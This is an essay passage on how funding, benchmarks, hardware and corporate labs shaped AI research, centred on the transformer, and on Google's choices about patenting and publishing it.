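Most of these projects had plenty of examples to learn from and a score that a computer could calculate at little expense, though search and chatbots depended more on human judges. Translation methods spread to language models and then to recommenders, while recommendation methods mostly stayed in recommendation.

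At $2 an hour per GPU, training Montreal's best attention system would have cost about $500, and training the big transformer about $1,300. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) cites an estimate of more than $12 million for GPT-3, about 9,000 times as much as the transformer. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, which probably cost far more than the final runs in the two cheaper projects. Even so, the inventions needed much less computing than the products that later used them. Noam Shazeer told Patel that a leading laboratory now has perhaps a million times as much computing power as it took to train the transformer.

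### Choosing the problem

Funders most obviously influence what researchers work on, as when DARPA's contest gave Google a reason to translate Arabic and Chinese. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* cites evidence that company researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and give less attention to ethics and health care. An essay in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also examines how private companies have narrowed the range of AI research.

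In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) give commercial problems much of the credit for recent progress. They suggest that a machine needed "a market for artificial customer service agents" to pass the Turing test, and did not need a theory of the mind. OpenAI doesn't fit this account well, because it had no customer service business when it trained GPT-1. Google had billions of customers but kept its chatbot from the public.

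Whittaker (2021) is more critical of the same companies, arguing in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the decade's advances came mainly from data and computing power that a few firms controlled, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. In Whittaker's view, this gave the firms influence over universities and their own staff, much as the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters during the Cold War. In an interview published as the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, Whittaker ties the rise of AI to "surveillance advertising", the business of collecting personal data to target adverts.

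Advertising paid for a large share of the work, but not all the data came from the advertising business. Google's ranking systems and YouTube's recommender learned from what users did, while the transformer learned from public collections of translations and GPT-1 from unpublished books. Whittaker also underrates technique. The base transformer beat one of Google's earlier translation networks on German with a seventh of the computation, and concentrated resources don't easily explain a method that does better with less. Whittaker's argument is much stronger for GPT-3, which OpenAI could not have trained without a very rich partner.

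### Choosing the measure

According to Koch and Peterson, AI's reliance on benchmarks, or standard tests with a numerical score, goes back to DARPA in the 1980s. Some earlier grants had come with few conditions, and a language researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembers them as "patient money". After rule-based AI failed to deliver what its supporters had promised, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a different system in 1985. Research groups would test their programs on unseen data, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every group would have to share its methods.

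DARPA held the first competition in 1987, on speech recognition. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively. Researchers had argued for years about which approach was better, and now they could answer the question from the scores. DARPA later held translation contests too, in which Google competed for the highest BLEU score.

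Koch and Peterson think benchmarks eventually reduced the field to a "monoculture" of ever larger neural networks. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is a small change to the method that holds the record. Publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on rival methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks stayed roughly level. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are hard to understand, so reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores.

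Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because researchers used them for about 25 years before 2012 while pursuing many different methods. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and say that neural networks pulled ahead once GPUs and large datasets became available because other methods couldn't make as much use of them. New ideas could also succeed despite low scores. Montreal's attention system scored lower than the older program Moses, but attention went on to change the field.

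Critics also question whether small improvements in scores mean much. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which the winning method depended on the choice of test, or random variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats Koch and Peterson's point that the tests suit deep learning because engineers can reliably raise its scores by making the networks bigger.

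But benchmarks also helped neural networks gain acceptance when they were unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that many people would have kept dismissing neural networks if they hadn't achieved striking results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Strong benchmark results could also help a new method replace today's favored ones, but only if its inventors can afford to train it at the size needed to get those results.

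### Choosing the hardware

Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades because the available machines and software did not suit them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to run a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

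Capsule networks may be a more recent example of a method held back by hardware. Their designers wanted them to handle rotated objects better than ordinary image networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which engineers have optimized for multiplying tables of numbers. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that already have paying users, as Google did with the TPU.

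The transformer mainly multiplies such tables, so it suited this hardware very well. Shazeer told Patel that deep learning took off largely because arithmetic had come to need far fewer resources than moving data. Patel asked what AI would look like if the reverse were true. Jeff Dean replied that it would do "a lot more lookups into very large memories", which is roughly how Google's 2007 translator worked.

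Hardware explains only part of the transformer's success, since a faster chip wouldn't have helped LSTMs make better use of earlier text. Hooker accepts that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing programs for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which helps to create a market for them. Shazeer gave the example of low-precision arithmetic, which algorithm designers find irritating. Chip designers won't offer it if they only ask algorithm designers what they want. Someone has to consider both the hardware and the algorithms to see that it makes a model much cheaper to run. Google employs both kinds of specialist, but a university group with an unusual idea can rarely order a chip designed for that idea. *Beyond Moore's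 Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

### How much of the research companies do

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the growth of corporate AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. The Brookings article gives their main figures, with an update for benchmarks:

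| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to work in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the best model, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies probably produce most of the notable AI models because they have more money to spend. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023.

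Companies' share of the papers is much smaller than their share of the big models. The 38% counts every paper with at least one industry co-author, so the other 62% came entirely from outside industry. Papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). But the figure doesn't show whether this is because the papers are better, the companies' models are famous or other researchers depend on the companies' tools. Model size is also a better measure of spending than of new ideas.

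In *The Great Transformer* (2021), Dieuwertje Luitse and Wiebke Denkena argued that the transformer had increased the power of large technology companies by starting a race to build bigger models. Their main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI licensed to Microsoft and offered to other firms as a paid service. In a later paper, van der Vlist, Helmond, Luitse and colleagues quoted the claim that "There is no AI without Big Tech". In the AI Now Institute's *What if Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers?*, Sarah Myers West said that there are many ways to build AI, but that the industry settled on very large models while companies that sell cloud computing dominated the laboratories.

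This argument is right about GPT-3 but less convincing about the transformer. Inventing the design gave Google no control over OpenAI, Cohere or DeepSeek, which all used it. Computing power was the scarce resource, and Microsoft gained a large share of OpenAI by supplying it.

The effect of corporate money also depends on how a company distributes it. Koch and Peterson quote an Apple scientist who called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement while a new idea may fail. Google Brain let researchers decide how to use their own shares of its chips, and Shazeer thinks this made people more willing to abandon failing work. Google has mostly allocated chips for its Gemini models top-down, which has led to more collaboration but also encourages teams to insist that their projects are going well to get more chips.

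*Study*, by Eastwood, quotes Thompson as saying that industry's strength "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products. Companies also gave universities free tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Thompson and Ahmed worry more about whether academics can still build their own models, for example to check a company's model for unfairness. Canada's national computing service could meet only a fifth of researchers' demand for GPUs in recent years.

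### What universities and public money contributed

Publicly funded researchers in Montreal developed attention, the part of the transformer named in the title of the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". According to Communications of the ACM, their field, neural networks, remained marginal until the 2010s, and much of its progress came from university groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York and from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano. Geoffrey Hinton had moved to Toronto partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on the "Star Wars" missile defense program. From 2004, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that receives public money, supported a neural network program that Hinton led.

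Some firms did invest in neural networks during this period. Bell Labs used them to read handwritten digits, with examples from the US Postal Service, and designed special chips for them. By 1996, check-reading machines used its technology. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped build that system, so corporate money supported two future leaders of the academic revival.

Universities then gave companies a method they had largely overlooked. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech recognition system the company had been developing for over ten years. Whittaker leaves out most of this earlier work when she claims that recent advances came mainly from corporate resources.

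Another reply to Whittaker is that no single company's money was essential, because several groups were working on similar ideas. But their work is weak evidence that universities would have invented the transformer without any corporate money, because its closest competitors were at Facebook and Google-owned DeepMind.

### Why Google published and patented the transformer

Google first applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before the paper appeared. The order mattered because in many countries, publishing an invention before applying can forfeit the right to a patent. The US patent, granted in October 2019, lists all eight authors as inventors and covers a network with an encoder and a decoder. In 2023, Google obtained a separate patent on a decoder-only design, the type GPT models use.

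Large technology companies often collect patents to discourage rivals from suing them. Google may have patented the transformer for the same reason, since it isn't known to have sued anyone for using transformers.

Corporate laboratories normally published their research at the time. Koch and Peterson explain that publishing kept academics working on questions that interested companies and helped train future employees. They also cite Bengio's view that a company's advantage lay in its private data, because the models rarely changed. By that reasoning, a better translation network must have seemed safe to share.

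Patel asked Shazeer whether Google should have kept the transformer secret, given how much money other companies had made from it. Shazeer said Google had probably needed to see what others did with it to understand how big the opportunity was. He added that AI isn't "a fixed pie" and that it had been nice to see the transformer spread.

Google gained from publishing its transformer research. It used BERT in Search, and outsiders improved the technology. Researchers at Stanford, for example, wrote FlashAttention. But OpenAI had its first GPT model within a year of "Attention Is All You Need", and ChatGPT later forced Google to catch up in a market it could have entered first. Secrecy might have delayed competitors by a year or two, but it would have been hard to maintain for longer because the inventors left for other companies and took their knowledge with them.

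### Publishing less

A company can also stop its employees from publishing or releasing their work, as Google did with Meena. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked for the paper to be withdrawn or Google employees' names removed from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* used that week's events to warn that corporate money can lower standards of transparency. At the time, Alphabet's laboratories were publishing twice as much at the main AI conferences as any other company or university.

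After ChatGPT's release, companies had a stronger commercial reason for secrecy. The *Washington Post* reported that Dean told Google's researchers in February 2023 to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. The next month OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. The transformer paper had given all of these details. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI.

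Shazeer confirmed to Patel that Google does "publish a little less". Dean said the company publishes some work immediately and holds other work until it is in a product, as it often did with new methods for taking photos in the dark on its Pixel phones. He said it sometimes gives only a brief description, and may never publish the techniques it considers most important.

Recommendation research has stayed more open. In 2026 Meta and Snapchat both published detailed accounts of systems they were using. A rival can copy Meta's network but not its records of what billions of people watched and liked, so Bengio's argument about private data still holds for recommendation. Private data no longer protects the makers of language models as much, because much of their training text comes from the public web and any company with enough chips can use a published method.
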